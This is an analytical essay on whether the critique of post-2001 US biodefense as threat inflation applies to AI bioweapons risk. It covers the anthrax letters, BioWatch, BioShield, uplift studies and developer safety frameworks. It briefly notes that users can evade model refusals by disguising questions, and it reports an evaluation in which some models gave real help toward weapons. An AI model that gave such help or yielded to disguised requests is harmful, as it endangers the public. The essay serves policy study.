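# Does the threat-inflation critique of post-2001 biodefense apply to AI bioweapons risk?

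## Background: biodefense after 2001 and biological testing of AI models

Biodefense is protecting people against diseases spread on purpose. In the United States it was a fairly small specialty until the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Over the following years Congress provided tens of billions of dollars for civilian biodefense. Critics objected that officials had exaggerated the threat and that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

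Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the first dangers they look for. Skeptics say these companies exaggerate the threat, as critics said of biodefense programs after 2001. Whether the criticism applies to AI depends on what the critics of biodefense claimed and how the programs they criticized came about.

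### The anthrax letters

The fullest official account of the 2001 anthrax attacks is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores in two batches. The first batch, postmarked September 18, went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the New York Post; the second, three weeks later, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators never found the fifth envelope but inferred it from an outbreak at a publishing company in Boca Raton, Florida. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died, including two postal workers. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and the Postal Service closed a sorting center in Washington for more than two years and another in New Jersey for more than three. The attacks killed few people but caused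 great disruption, which is one reason people still disagree about how serious they were.

The notes inside bore the date of the September 11 attacks and ended with the words "Allah is great." Many in Washington, in both parties, suspected a link to the attacks. On October 12, Vice President Dick Cheney called it "reasonable" to assume a connection with the hijackings (Kim 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*). President Bush was more careful three days later, telling reporters that there might be "some possible link" to Osama bin Laden but that "we have no hard data yet" (*Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi of Italy*, 2001, Public Papers of the Presidents). Richard Gephardt, who led the House Democrats, conceded that nobody could prove a link but added "I think we all suspect that," according to the State Department's International Information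 Programs.

Most of the public agreed. A Newsweek poll that month found that 63 percent of Americans thought bin Laden's network was probably responsible, according to WaterWorld's *Water supply seen among likely terrorist targets according to new poll* (2001). Gallup (2001) found that 52 percent thought a sustained bioterrorism campaign was beginning. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism scholar, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, that the letters shaped Bush's whole view of the period because they seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction inside the country.

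The FBI soon leaned away from the foreign explanation. On November 9, 2001, officials told reporters that they were probably looking for a lone man in the United States who had some scientific training and no ties to terrorist groups, and who had used September 11 as cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Loner Likely Sent Anthrax, FBI Says* reports that they thought the English phrasing and lack of Arabic did not match earlier attacks by Islamists, and that the writer may have wanted to throw suspicion on Middle Easterners. The profile was tentative, and the Justice Department later acknowledged that in the early years investigators did not know whether a state, a foreign organization, a domestic group or an individual had sent the letters. Congress therefore legislated while the foreign explanation was still open, but the main biodefense statutes, the first of which Bush signed in June 2002, became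 law at least seven months after the FBI had publicly said that it leaned toward a domestic culprit.

The case took seven years and went badly wrong at least once. The FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, became widely known in August 2002, but genetic analysis later led investigators to exclude him. By 2007 the same analysis had led them to a single flask of spores that Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher at that laboratory, had created and maintained. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone.

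An independent scientific committee found that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources, and it offered no view on Ivins's guilt, according to the National Academies' summary, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The FBI's attribution rests on both laboratory evidence and ordinary detective work. If it is right, the attack that did most to launch modern American biodefense came from within the government's own biodefense research.

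### The federal response

Bush created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House on October 8, 2001, before most of the anthrax letters had come to light. Congress voted emergency appropriations that autumn and winter, part of which went to vaccines and to state and local health departments. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 tightened control over a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and gave a legal basis to the national stockpile of emergency drugs, a modest program that dated from 1999. In November, the Homeland Security Act merged 22 federal organizations, with about 180,000 employees, into the Department of Homeland Security. Kim argues that the government responded to September 11 and the anthrax letters as though they were one event, and that public health became a branch of counterterrorism as a result.

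Bush announced the two best-known programs in his January 2003 State of the Union address. One of them, BioWatch, is a network of air samplers on rooftops and in subways and airports. Workers remove the filters by hand and laboratories check them for pathogens, which the Florida public radio station WUSF (2015) reported can take up to 36 hours. The system spread to more than 30 cities. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), by 2012 it had produced repeated false alarms, which local health authorities had disregarded each time, and nobody had found evidence of a deliberate release.

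The Department of Homeland Security canceled a faster, automated version of BioWatch in April 2014. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that officials did not fully understand which types and sizes of attack the existing samplers could detect. The department still funds BioWatch, and its notice to grant applicants, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), lists an expected $10 million for 20 awards.

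Project BioShield, which Bush signed into law in July 2004, was meant to give drug companies a market for treatments against diseases that almost nobody catches. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* explains that the health secretary could promise to buy a vaccine or drug (officials call these medical countermeasures) up to eight years before the company was likely to deliver it, and before regulators had approved it. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for this over ten years. At first, a company was paid nothing until it delivered a substantial part of the order, so it still bore the risk that its product would fail. The first contract, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, failed when the manufacturer missed a milestone and the government canceled. Congress responded in 2006 by allowing partial payments before delivery and creating a permanent agency, the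 Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, to support products through development.

BioShield also included emergency use authorization, which lets regulators release unapproved medical products in a crisis. These authorizations have had little to do with terrorism.

All of these institutions existed before the FBI traced the spores to Ivins's flask, and all of them remained afterward. Kim borrows the biodefense scholar Richard Danzig's phrase "punctuated evolution" for the pattern in which policy changes only after a shock and each new layer is added to the last. Elbe (2014), in *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, cites the new development agency, which Congress renewed in 2013, as evidence that the commitment was lasting and not just a reflex. The two readings are compatible, because a hurried response can last. The fact that it lasted is not evidence that the original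 estimate of the threat was correct.

### What threat inflation means

Threat inflation is presenting a danger as more likely, more imminent or more severe than the available evidence supports. Because the standard is the evidence available at the time, a failed prediction does not by itself show that someone inflated a threat. People can also inflate a threat in good faith. Cheney, for example, may have believed everything he said in October 2001. Critics of biodefense combined three claims under the term "threat inflation", and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

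The claim about probability is that officials overstated the chance or imminence of a biological attack by terrorists. Much of the later record supports this. In a CTC Sentinel survey of what terrorist groups did in the following decades, Bergen finds only crude weapons of low lethality, even from the Islamic State, which at its height could tax a population larger than New York City's. But the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because twenty-five quiet years are compatible with a yearly chance of zero and also with one of one or two percent.

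Critics also argue that officials overstated the consequences of an attack, planning for mass death when real attacks had killed few people. The anthrax letters killed five. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that recruited scientists, killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Defenders of the spending answer that neither weapon was contagious and that an epidemic can kill far more people, as COVID-19 did.

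The claim about money is that the first two errors led to spending on the wrong things. This claim matters most politically, but it doesn't necessarily follow from those errors. An official might overstate the probability of an attack tenfold and still choose a worthwhile program, if the potential harm were large enough or the program were useful for other purposes. For example, health officials used emergency use authorization to release antiviral drugs and test kits during the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, and used it again for COVID-19 in 2020. The benefit was uneven. Kim argues that the United States was slow to expand COVID-19 testing but quick to authorize vaccines because its rules had developed around handing out medicine after an attack. Officials may also estimate the threat correctly and buy a poor defense, and GAO's doubts about BioWatch would apply however likely an attack was.

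### How a frontier developer handles biological risk

AI developers have safety frameworks rather than anything like BioShield. In these documents, each company sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and the companies revise them often, but the procedure is broadly the same.

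The company first picks a type of danger, often biological weapons. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. The threshold normally specifies whom the model could help as well as what it could do. For instance, a model might reach the threshold if it could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help toward causing serious biological harm that they could not otherwise cause. Before release, staff and outside specialists test the model, using methods that range from written questions on laboratory problems to trials with human participants. If the results reach the threshold, or come close enough that the company cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) and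 reserving some abilities for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The safeguards can fail, since users can sometimes get past a refusal by disguising the question.

Anthropic switched on stronger biological safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same when it released its ChatGPT agent that July. Both acted as a precaution and said they had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring those safeguards. Some readers will see acting on a risk that cannot be excluded as ordinary prudence, while others will see a standard of proof under which the alarm can never be wrong.

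The tests aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. An uplift study compares a group that has the model with a group that does not. Suppose, hypothetically, that four of 40 people succeed at a harmless stand-in task using the internet, while six of another 40 succeed with the model's help. The uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Both figures are correct but give very different impressions. With groups this small, a difference of two people could easily be due to chance.

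Testers include the comparison group because much of the danger predates AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that even non-experts can already find the basic information needed to cause biological harm, and that a design produced by an AI model is only a digital prediction until someone makes it. If a model only repeats information available in a library, its answer may be alarming but provides no uplift.

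Uplift is also only one part of a threat estimate. The expected yearly harm from biological attacks is roughly the number of people who attempt one, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attack causes. An uplift study measures a change in the chance of success, usually for only some of the steps an attack requires. It doesn't measure how many people want to carry out an attack, which is what officials and critics argued about after 2001.

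### The question

The critique of biodefense concerned a national spending program. Those who extend it to AI apply it to companies' choices of what to test first and what to restrict, so the question is which of the three claims also hold for those choices.

The claim about probability needs restating to apply to AI. Developers typically say that a model might raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, which can be true even if attempts remain extremely rare. A critic must therefore show that the uplift is smaller than the company suggests, or that so few people try that it hardly matters. The claim about consequences needs the least change, because developers and biodefense planners fear the same sort of event. The claim about money changes most, because developers spend their own funds. If their priority is wrong, the other harms are that models refuse biologists' legitimate questions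 and companies test less carefully for other dangers. The public is also harmed if CSET is right that attention to AI alone may draw governments away from older gaps in biosecurity.

Bergen, for one, regards the fear of terrorist superweapons after 2001 as hype but takes the warnings about AI seriously. Four disputed differences could justify treating the two cases differently. Government officials set the priorities of biodefense, while the people raising the alarm about AI include the heads of the companies that sell it. Testing a model costs far less than stockpiling vaccines and drugs for a whole country. Developers can measure uplift by experiment, whereas planners after 2001 relied largely on intelligence reports and imagined scenarios. And AI models gain new abilities within months, so a reassuring result for one model may not hold for its successor.

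## The case that the critique applies to AI

Officials and experts have predicted mass-casualty biological terrorism for about thirty years, and it has not happened. People who extend the biodefense critique to AI think the predictions failed because forecasters confused knowing about a weapon with being able to make one. They say AI developers make the same mistake when they treat a model's knowledge of biology as a measure of danger. The fullest version of the argument was published seventeen years before ChatGPT was released.

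### Leitenberg's argument

Milton Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, argued that the threat of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" over the previous decade. In the foreword, Douglas Lovelace, who directed the college's Strategic Studies Institute, wrote that the federal government had committed almost $30 billion within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis." Leitenberg counted more than $22 billion over four fiscal years for civilian programs alone.

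Leitenberg used "threat analysis" to mean a study of who particular potential attackers were, what they wanted and what they could do. GAO had reported in 1999 that nobody in the government had ever prepared one, and he found no sign in its later reports that this had changed. He contrasted ordinary military intelligence, in which analysts assess a tank or submarine that exists, with estimates of bioterrorism, which were almost entirely hypothetical. These estimates rarely concerned an identifiable group and relied on worst-case assumptions about what terrorists might be able to do in the future.

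He listed several faults in the public discussion between 1995 and 2000, including spurious statistics. Analysts had counted hoaxes as biological events, so a slip of paper with the word "anthrax" on it could be included in the totals. Databases that separated hoaxes from real events contained very few real ones, most of them chemical. One compilation recorded a single death from biological and chemical terrorism in the United States between 1900 and 2000.

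Another fault was making predictions that nobody could know were true, such as the slogan that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. In January 2005, Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, was still calling an attack inevitable within ten years, but none occurred in that time. Leitenberg also thought that officials exaggerated the consequences of an attack. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, had written in the late 1990s that a small quantity of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg replied that a much larger quantity might kill 95,000 people or nobody, depending on its quality, the weather and the method of release.

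His most influential point was that making a biological weapon takes five steps, and failure at any of them defeats the whole project. Someone must obtain the right strain of a pathogen, handle it correctly, grow it so that it has the right characteristics, store it and scale up production, and disperse it. Officials tended to describe the materials and equipment, which are fairly easy to buy, and to say little about the competence needed to use them.

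People who thought the threat urgent responded by citing a secret Pentagon project of the late 1990s, in which a small team made a harmless stand-in for anthrax with equipment bought on the open market. One proponent of this view said that only one of about four participants had any training in biology. According to Leitenberg, however, the team had eight to ten members on site, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked its work, down to the decimal points in its calculations. He said the organizers had made sure the project would succeed because they wanted to know whether such a workshop would give off detectable signs.

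The project was therefore poor evidence that amateurs could make a weapon, but it matters to the argument about AI because developers worry that a model could do for an amateur what those specialists did for the team. Leitenberg called the claims about terrorists' abilities grossly exaggerated "except in the case of recruitment of highly experienced professionals," for which he saw no evidence as of 2000. Whether his argument applies to AI depends largely on whether a chatbot can replace such a recruit.

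He also argued that exaggeration, besides wasting money, advertised the weapons to terrorists. His evidence was an April 1999 memorandum by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when its enemy "drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were easy to make. He also recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start. Warnings that a chatbot could make bioterrorism easy might have the same effect, although no similar memorandum about AI has come to light.

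The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, recommended the monograph as an antidote to pervasive exaggeration. Alan Pearson was more critical in *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of Leitenberg's previous book. Pearson agreed that a major attack was probably unlikely for some time to come. But he complained that Leitenberg dealt only briefly with advances in biology, pointing out that experts had been predicting trouble from them for nearly twenty years. Pearson thought the chance of an attack might be greater than Leitenberg believed, because trends are hard to see in so few cases.

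Leitenberg addressed the objection again in the monograph. Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, had told Congress in February 2005 that terrorists' current abilities mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" put weapons within their reach. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" covers a longer period than the several years Epstein was discussing. He limited his own conclusions to the near future and excluded forecasts about later decades. He was right about the near future, but 2026 falls in the period he declined to discuss.

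### What terrorists have tried

The historical record behind Leitenberg's argument is short. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh grew salmonella and put it on food in an Oregon town to influence a local election. Nobody died. Leitenberg knew of no other terrorist group that had grown a pathogen, leaving aside the unidentified sender of the anthrax letters. Some other cases that journalists and scholars often cited turned out never to have happened.

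Aum Shinrikyo is the most important case because it had nearly every resource a terrorist group could want. Bergen's CTC Sentinel survey reports that the cult had tens of thousands of followers, access to hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits from among Japan's best graduates. It spent about four years trying to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. According to Leitenberg, it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax and never had a culture that produced botulinum toxin. Its biological attacks failed, and it used a chemical weapon to kill people on the Tokyo subway.

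Danzig, whose estimates Leitenberg had attacked, later led the most detailed study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). It drew on the accounts of insiders, some of whom were on death row. At the launch of the first edition, Danzig explained why the cult's chemical and biological results differed. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This difference is probably the best historical evidence that written instructions are not enough.

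Aum is also evidence against complacency. Bleek concluded in a *CNS Issue Brief* for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. It had the motive and the money and lacked only the competence, which an AI model might supply to a similar group today.

Al-Qaeda made less progress. Leitenberg reconstructed its program from documents that American forces found in Afghanistan in late 2001. A Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate collected scientific papers and equipment lists for the group but would not do laboratory work. Yazid Sufaat, who was supposed to do that work, had a bachelor's degree and had run a company that tested blood and urine for drugs. Malaysia arrested him in December 2001, and Leitenberg found no sign that the group ever obtained a dangerous strain.

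A presidential commission on intelligence reported in March 2005 that al-Qaeda's program had been more advanced than analysts had believed, and cited reports that the group had isolated cultures of what the commission called Agent X. Leitenberg left the question open because the commission itself raised doubts about the reports' reliability. One member said they deserved as much skepticism as the earlier claims about Iraq's weapons. If the reports were true, al-Qaeda was closer to a weapon than Leitenberg thought, and the American invasion did more to stop it than its lack of skill did.

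Officials exaggerated some of the minor plots as well. In January 2003 British police raided a London flat and found castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, and a recipe copied from the internet. A first field test seemed to detect ricin. Government scientists found within two days that there was none, but one of their staff mistakenly told the police that there was. More than two years after the raid, a United Nations group told the Security Council that al-Qaeda's associates in Britain had come close to carrying out an attack.

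Later cases mostly involved chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The head of the CIA's operations against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, at lower concentrations than First World War armies had used. Bergen concludes that even with 40,000 foreign recruits, the group could not build an effective program. He also compares the anthrax letters with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, where a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the letters did.

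### The forecast for 2013

Official predictions are easiest to test when they include a date. In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had created, published *World at Risk*. The report stated that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency." The commission considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. It repeated the forecast in a 2010 report to President Obama, so it evidently did not think the world had acted decisively yet.

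The deadline passed without a biological or nuclear attack of the kind the commission feared. The Islamic State used chemical weapons slightly after the deadline, but the commission must have had something worse in mind, because al-Qaeda had already set off chlorine bombs before the commission wrote its forecast. Other forecasters did no better. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty event within five or ten years.

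A single failure of a "more likely than not" forecast proves little, since such a forecast should fail almost half the time. But the forecast looks worse when later years are included. An even chance over five years works out to about 13 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of no attack from the end of 2008 to late 2026 would be about one in twelve. The commission almost certainly put the risk too high, but a risk of one or two percent a year, which the years without an attack do not rule out, might still justify precautions.

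The forecast was also hard to refute because it was conditional. If governments had spent heavily and no attack had followed, the commission could have credited the spending. AI developers' warnings can have the same weakness. If a company restricts its model and nobody attacks, the company can credit the restrictions, while a skeptic can argue that there was never an attack to prevent.

### The argument applied to AI

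Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) made the case about AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in response to headlines suggesting that chatbots had put biological weapons within anyone's reach. They accepted that language models may make it easier for non-experts to find sensitive information, but thought that much of it, if not all, was already available to anyone with above-average search skills. They also argued that information is not the main obstacle. Pathogens are living things that change and respond to handling, so making a weapon takes a long process of trial and error that no text can replace. They considered the skill to handle pathogens a greater barrier than getting the materials.

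They supported this with history, as Leitenberg had, arguing that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were simple to develop. They called the risk hypothetical but did not dismiss it. They warned against both apathy and exaggeration, and worried that attention to AI would narrow governments' view of biological threats. They recommended structured assessments by governments, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. This is close to the threat analysis Leitenberg found missing in 2005.

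The argument is weakest where it separates information from skill, because troubleshooting, a large part of laboratory skill, can partly be put into words. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, makes this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026). He suggests that some of what people call tacit knowledge may be information that a model can hold but that no person can without years of practice. If he is right, a model could narrow the gap that Lentzos and colleagues describe, although it still could not give anyone manual skill.

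In his blog post *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni, a critic of American biodefense policy, applies Leitenberg's five steps directly to AI. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the three middle steps: handling a pathogen, growing it, and storing it and scaling up. He thinks the first step, getting the right strain, and the last, dispersing it, would remain big obstacles, and he complains that warnings about AI always leave them out.

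He therefore disagrees with Lentzos and colleagues about which part is hard. They see handling and growing the agent as the greatest barrier, and he thinks a model could help with that. The history is consistent with both views, since Aum failed to get a dangerous strain and, according to Leitenberg, apparently could not work successfully with the strains it had. But the two arguments cannot be combined to show that AI helps with nothing.

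Help with only three of the five steps can still be important. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance at each step, and so about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. If a model raises the chance at each of the three middle steps to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about 18 percent, nearly six times as high. If the chances of getting the strain and of dispersing it are instead 1 percent each, the same help still multiplies the overall chance by nearly six, but the result is less than one in ten thousand. Mauroni's argument depends on those two steps being very hard, and he does not estimate how hard they are.

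They may also be shrinking. Transformer reports that, as of February 2026, American law did not require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders, although senators had introduced a bill that would. Götting says that researchers understand the operational side of an attack, including dispersal, less well than the laboratory side. Hailey Wingo, a coauthor of the 2024 article with Lentzos, told Transformer that help with planning a release might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon.

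Mauroni also questions motive, asking why an angry loner would choose such a difficult weapon when he could buy a rifle, and why a state with an existing weapons program would need a chatbot. He challenges those who warn of AI-assisted terrorism to name one existing group with such an ambition. Aum sought biological weapons in the past, but he is right that the warnings seldom name anyone who seeks them now. He would rather spend money on laboratory security, intelligence about people who might attack, and preparation for natural pandemics.

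*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concluded that early regulation would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer. It described an "about-face" among experts. In 2023 they had warned that chatbots could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy, and some had called for a ban on models that anyone can download. By early 2024, after closer study, RAND had reported that then-current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

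ITIF's account of 2023 and early 2024 is fair, and the episode is a good example of a claim that went beyond its evidence. But RAND's finding was about the models of the time, and ITIF treated it as settling the matter. AI companies have since changed their language. Transformer notes that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Neither this shift in rhetoric nor the earlier one establishes whether the danger is real, but ITIF can no longer cite the direction of expert opinion in its favor.

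Skeptics continued to write in 2026, but the ones Bergen cites made a narrower claim. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin wrote in May that terrorists usually prefer accessible and reliable technologies. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote in July that terrorists are not technological pioneers "but they are often capable adopters." Both claims concern how quickly terrorists adopt new tools, and both are consistent with AI mattering once it is cheap and dependable.

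### Why attacks are rare

All of these writers rely on the rarity of past attacks. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay based on interviews with people who have worked in laboratories and biosecurity for decades. The implications for AI depend on why attacks are rare.

Biological attacks may be rare because they are hard to carry out. Aum's failures support this explanation, which is the one that Leitenberg and Lentzos and colleagues stress most. It is also the least reassuring explanation, because if difficulty has kept attacks rare, anything that reduces the difficulty makes them more likely, and their past rarity is no guide to the future. The argument was sound against the biodefense planners of 2001, but it can become a reason for concern about AI if the models do reduce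 the difficulty.

Biological attacks may instead be rare because few people want to carry them out. Olvera reports that many practitioners regard biological weapons as bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, or protect their own side without giving the plan away. For almost any goal, guns, bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, gave Transformer a simpler explanation: "most people don't want to do terrorism." If lack of interest is the main reason, a model that makes attacks easier would change little, because almost no one would attempt them.

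But how much someone wants a weapon depends partly on how easy it seems. A terrorist who picks a rifle over a pathogen may do so because the pathogen is hard to make. Zawahiri's interest grew when he heard that biological weapons were simple. Olvera replies that AI makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, so pathogens do not become relatively more attractive. Terrorists' use of AI so far offers some evidence for this. For a study that Bergen cites, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction. However, Olvera's reply applies only to people who choose among weapons by cost and control, not to someone who wants an epidemic for its own sake, as an apocalyptic cult might.

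The small number of known attempts is weak evidence that the barrier to bioterrorism is a lack of motive rather than difficulty. If difficulty were the barrier, many people should have tried and failed. Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and release a biological weapon through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters. The evidence is weak because people who expect to fail don't start, and some failed attempts may never have been discovered.

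Defenses may also have deterred or stopped attackers. If so, the spending that Leitenberg criticized did some good, and governments would need to strengthen their defenses as AI made attacks easier. But there is little evidence that air samplers or stockpiles deterred anyone, and countries without comparable programs had no mass-casualty biological attacks either. There is better evidence that arrests and military action stopped attackers. American forces overran al-Qaeda's site near Kandahar, and Malaysia arrested the man who was supposed to run the laboratory work. This fits Mauroni's preference for watching people over regulating models, but it does not support the idea that the threat was imaginary.

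The last possibility is that luck partly explains why serious biological attacks have been so rare. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. With so few cases, one competent person in Aum's laboratory might have changed the record. If luck did play a part, the danger was always greater than it looked, and AI adds to it.

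### How many people already have the skills

One way to separate skill from motive is to estimate how many people could already carry out an attack but have not. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis takes this as a sign that having the skills does not mean wanting to use them. But most biologists could not make a weapon, so Olvera asked two experts to estimate more closely how many Americans have the means to misuse the genetic material of viruses.

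Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 faculty members and doctoral students in the life sciences. He removed those without the relevant laboratory techniques or equipment, which left 20,000 to 30,000 people, though his stated percentages give slightly fewer. He then assumed only about a third of these could work out the method from published sources on their own, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including private companies would multiply the total by 1.5 to 3.

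Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people that included industry scientists and technicians. He assumed that one in ten people knew how to complete a particularly difficult late stage, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one in a hundred people could work unsupervised for the hundreds of days required. This left 40 to 70 people. The two experts disagreed mainly about how difficult that late stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

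Sharkey's and Montague's estimates of how many people could carry out a biological attack differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If Sharkey is right, thousands could but choose not to, so motive is the main barrier and AI matters less. If Montague is right, almost nobody could, so the lack of attacks is very weak evidence of what a larger group would do.

A statistical rule of thumb holds that if something has not happened in a given number of trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. If nobody in Sharkey's group, taken as 8,000 people, attempted an attack of this kind over ten years, that would be 80,000 person-years without an attempt, and the rate could still be as high as one attempt a year for every 27,000 people. On the same assumption, the rate for Montague's group, taken as 55 people, could be as high as one a year for every 180 people,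 which rules out very little.

Even Sharkey's larger number is less reassuring than it seems. If AI gave the same ability to another 100,000 people who were no more willing to use it than today's scientists, the record would still be compatible with almost four attempts a year. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could easily be zero. It also assumes that AI can provide the ability, which the skeptics deny, and that the newcomers would resemble the scientists. Unlike some people with access to a chatbot, the scientists have years of training, careers to lose, and colleagues who might notice something odd.

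## The case that AI is different

Peter Bergen agrees with the skeptics about the years after 2001 but thinks AI is different. He already accepts that officials can exaggerate this kind of threat, so his reasons for treating AI as an exception deserve attention.

### Bergen's argument

Bergen begins with the damage the hype did. The September 11 attacks surprised senior Bush officials, who in his account then went to the opposite extreme and assumed, among other things, that Saddam Hussein might give weapons to al-Qaeda. The war in Iraq killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Bergen thinks officials might have been more skeptical if they had known that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo had achieved little.

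He believes those groups failed because the barriers were so high, and gives several reasons to think the barriers may fall. Stanford scientists announced in August 2026 that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, which infect bacteria, not people. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. It judged that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. Terrorists are also often educated enough to use such help. Bergen and Swati Pandey found in 2006 that more than half of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks had gone to university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees.

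The evidence about education is the weakest of these. Terrorists were just as educated in the years when they failed, and they most often studied engineering, not biology. At most, this evidence shows that some groups already include people who could follow technical instructions if a model supplied good ones. The Tech Against Terrorism result is more relevant, but it is a rating of the models' answers and does not show whether anyone could act on them.

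Bergen concedes that creating new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. He warns against reading too much into a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery program proposed thousands of toxic compounds, since a list of compounds does not prove that anyone could make them. He also grants that terrorists tend to stick with guns and vehicles because they are easy to use. He ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark, made about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." That is a good reason not to dismiss a danger because it has no precedent, but it applies equally to every unprecedented danger, so it is not evidence that this one is likely.

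His other argument is that the threat feels real, rather than like politicized hype, because AI industry leaders are raising the alarm instead of politicians. His main example is an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organize. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it, although they are rivals who have publicly disagreed on many issues, as Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* points out. Companies seldom volunteer that their product could help someone cause a pandemic, so the letter is some evidence that they believe the risk is real.

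But politicians have been warning about AI alongside executives for about three years. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-formulated biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Congress a similar warning that July. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced their DNA-screening bill in February 2026, four months before the letter, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

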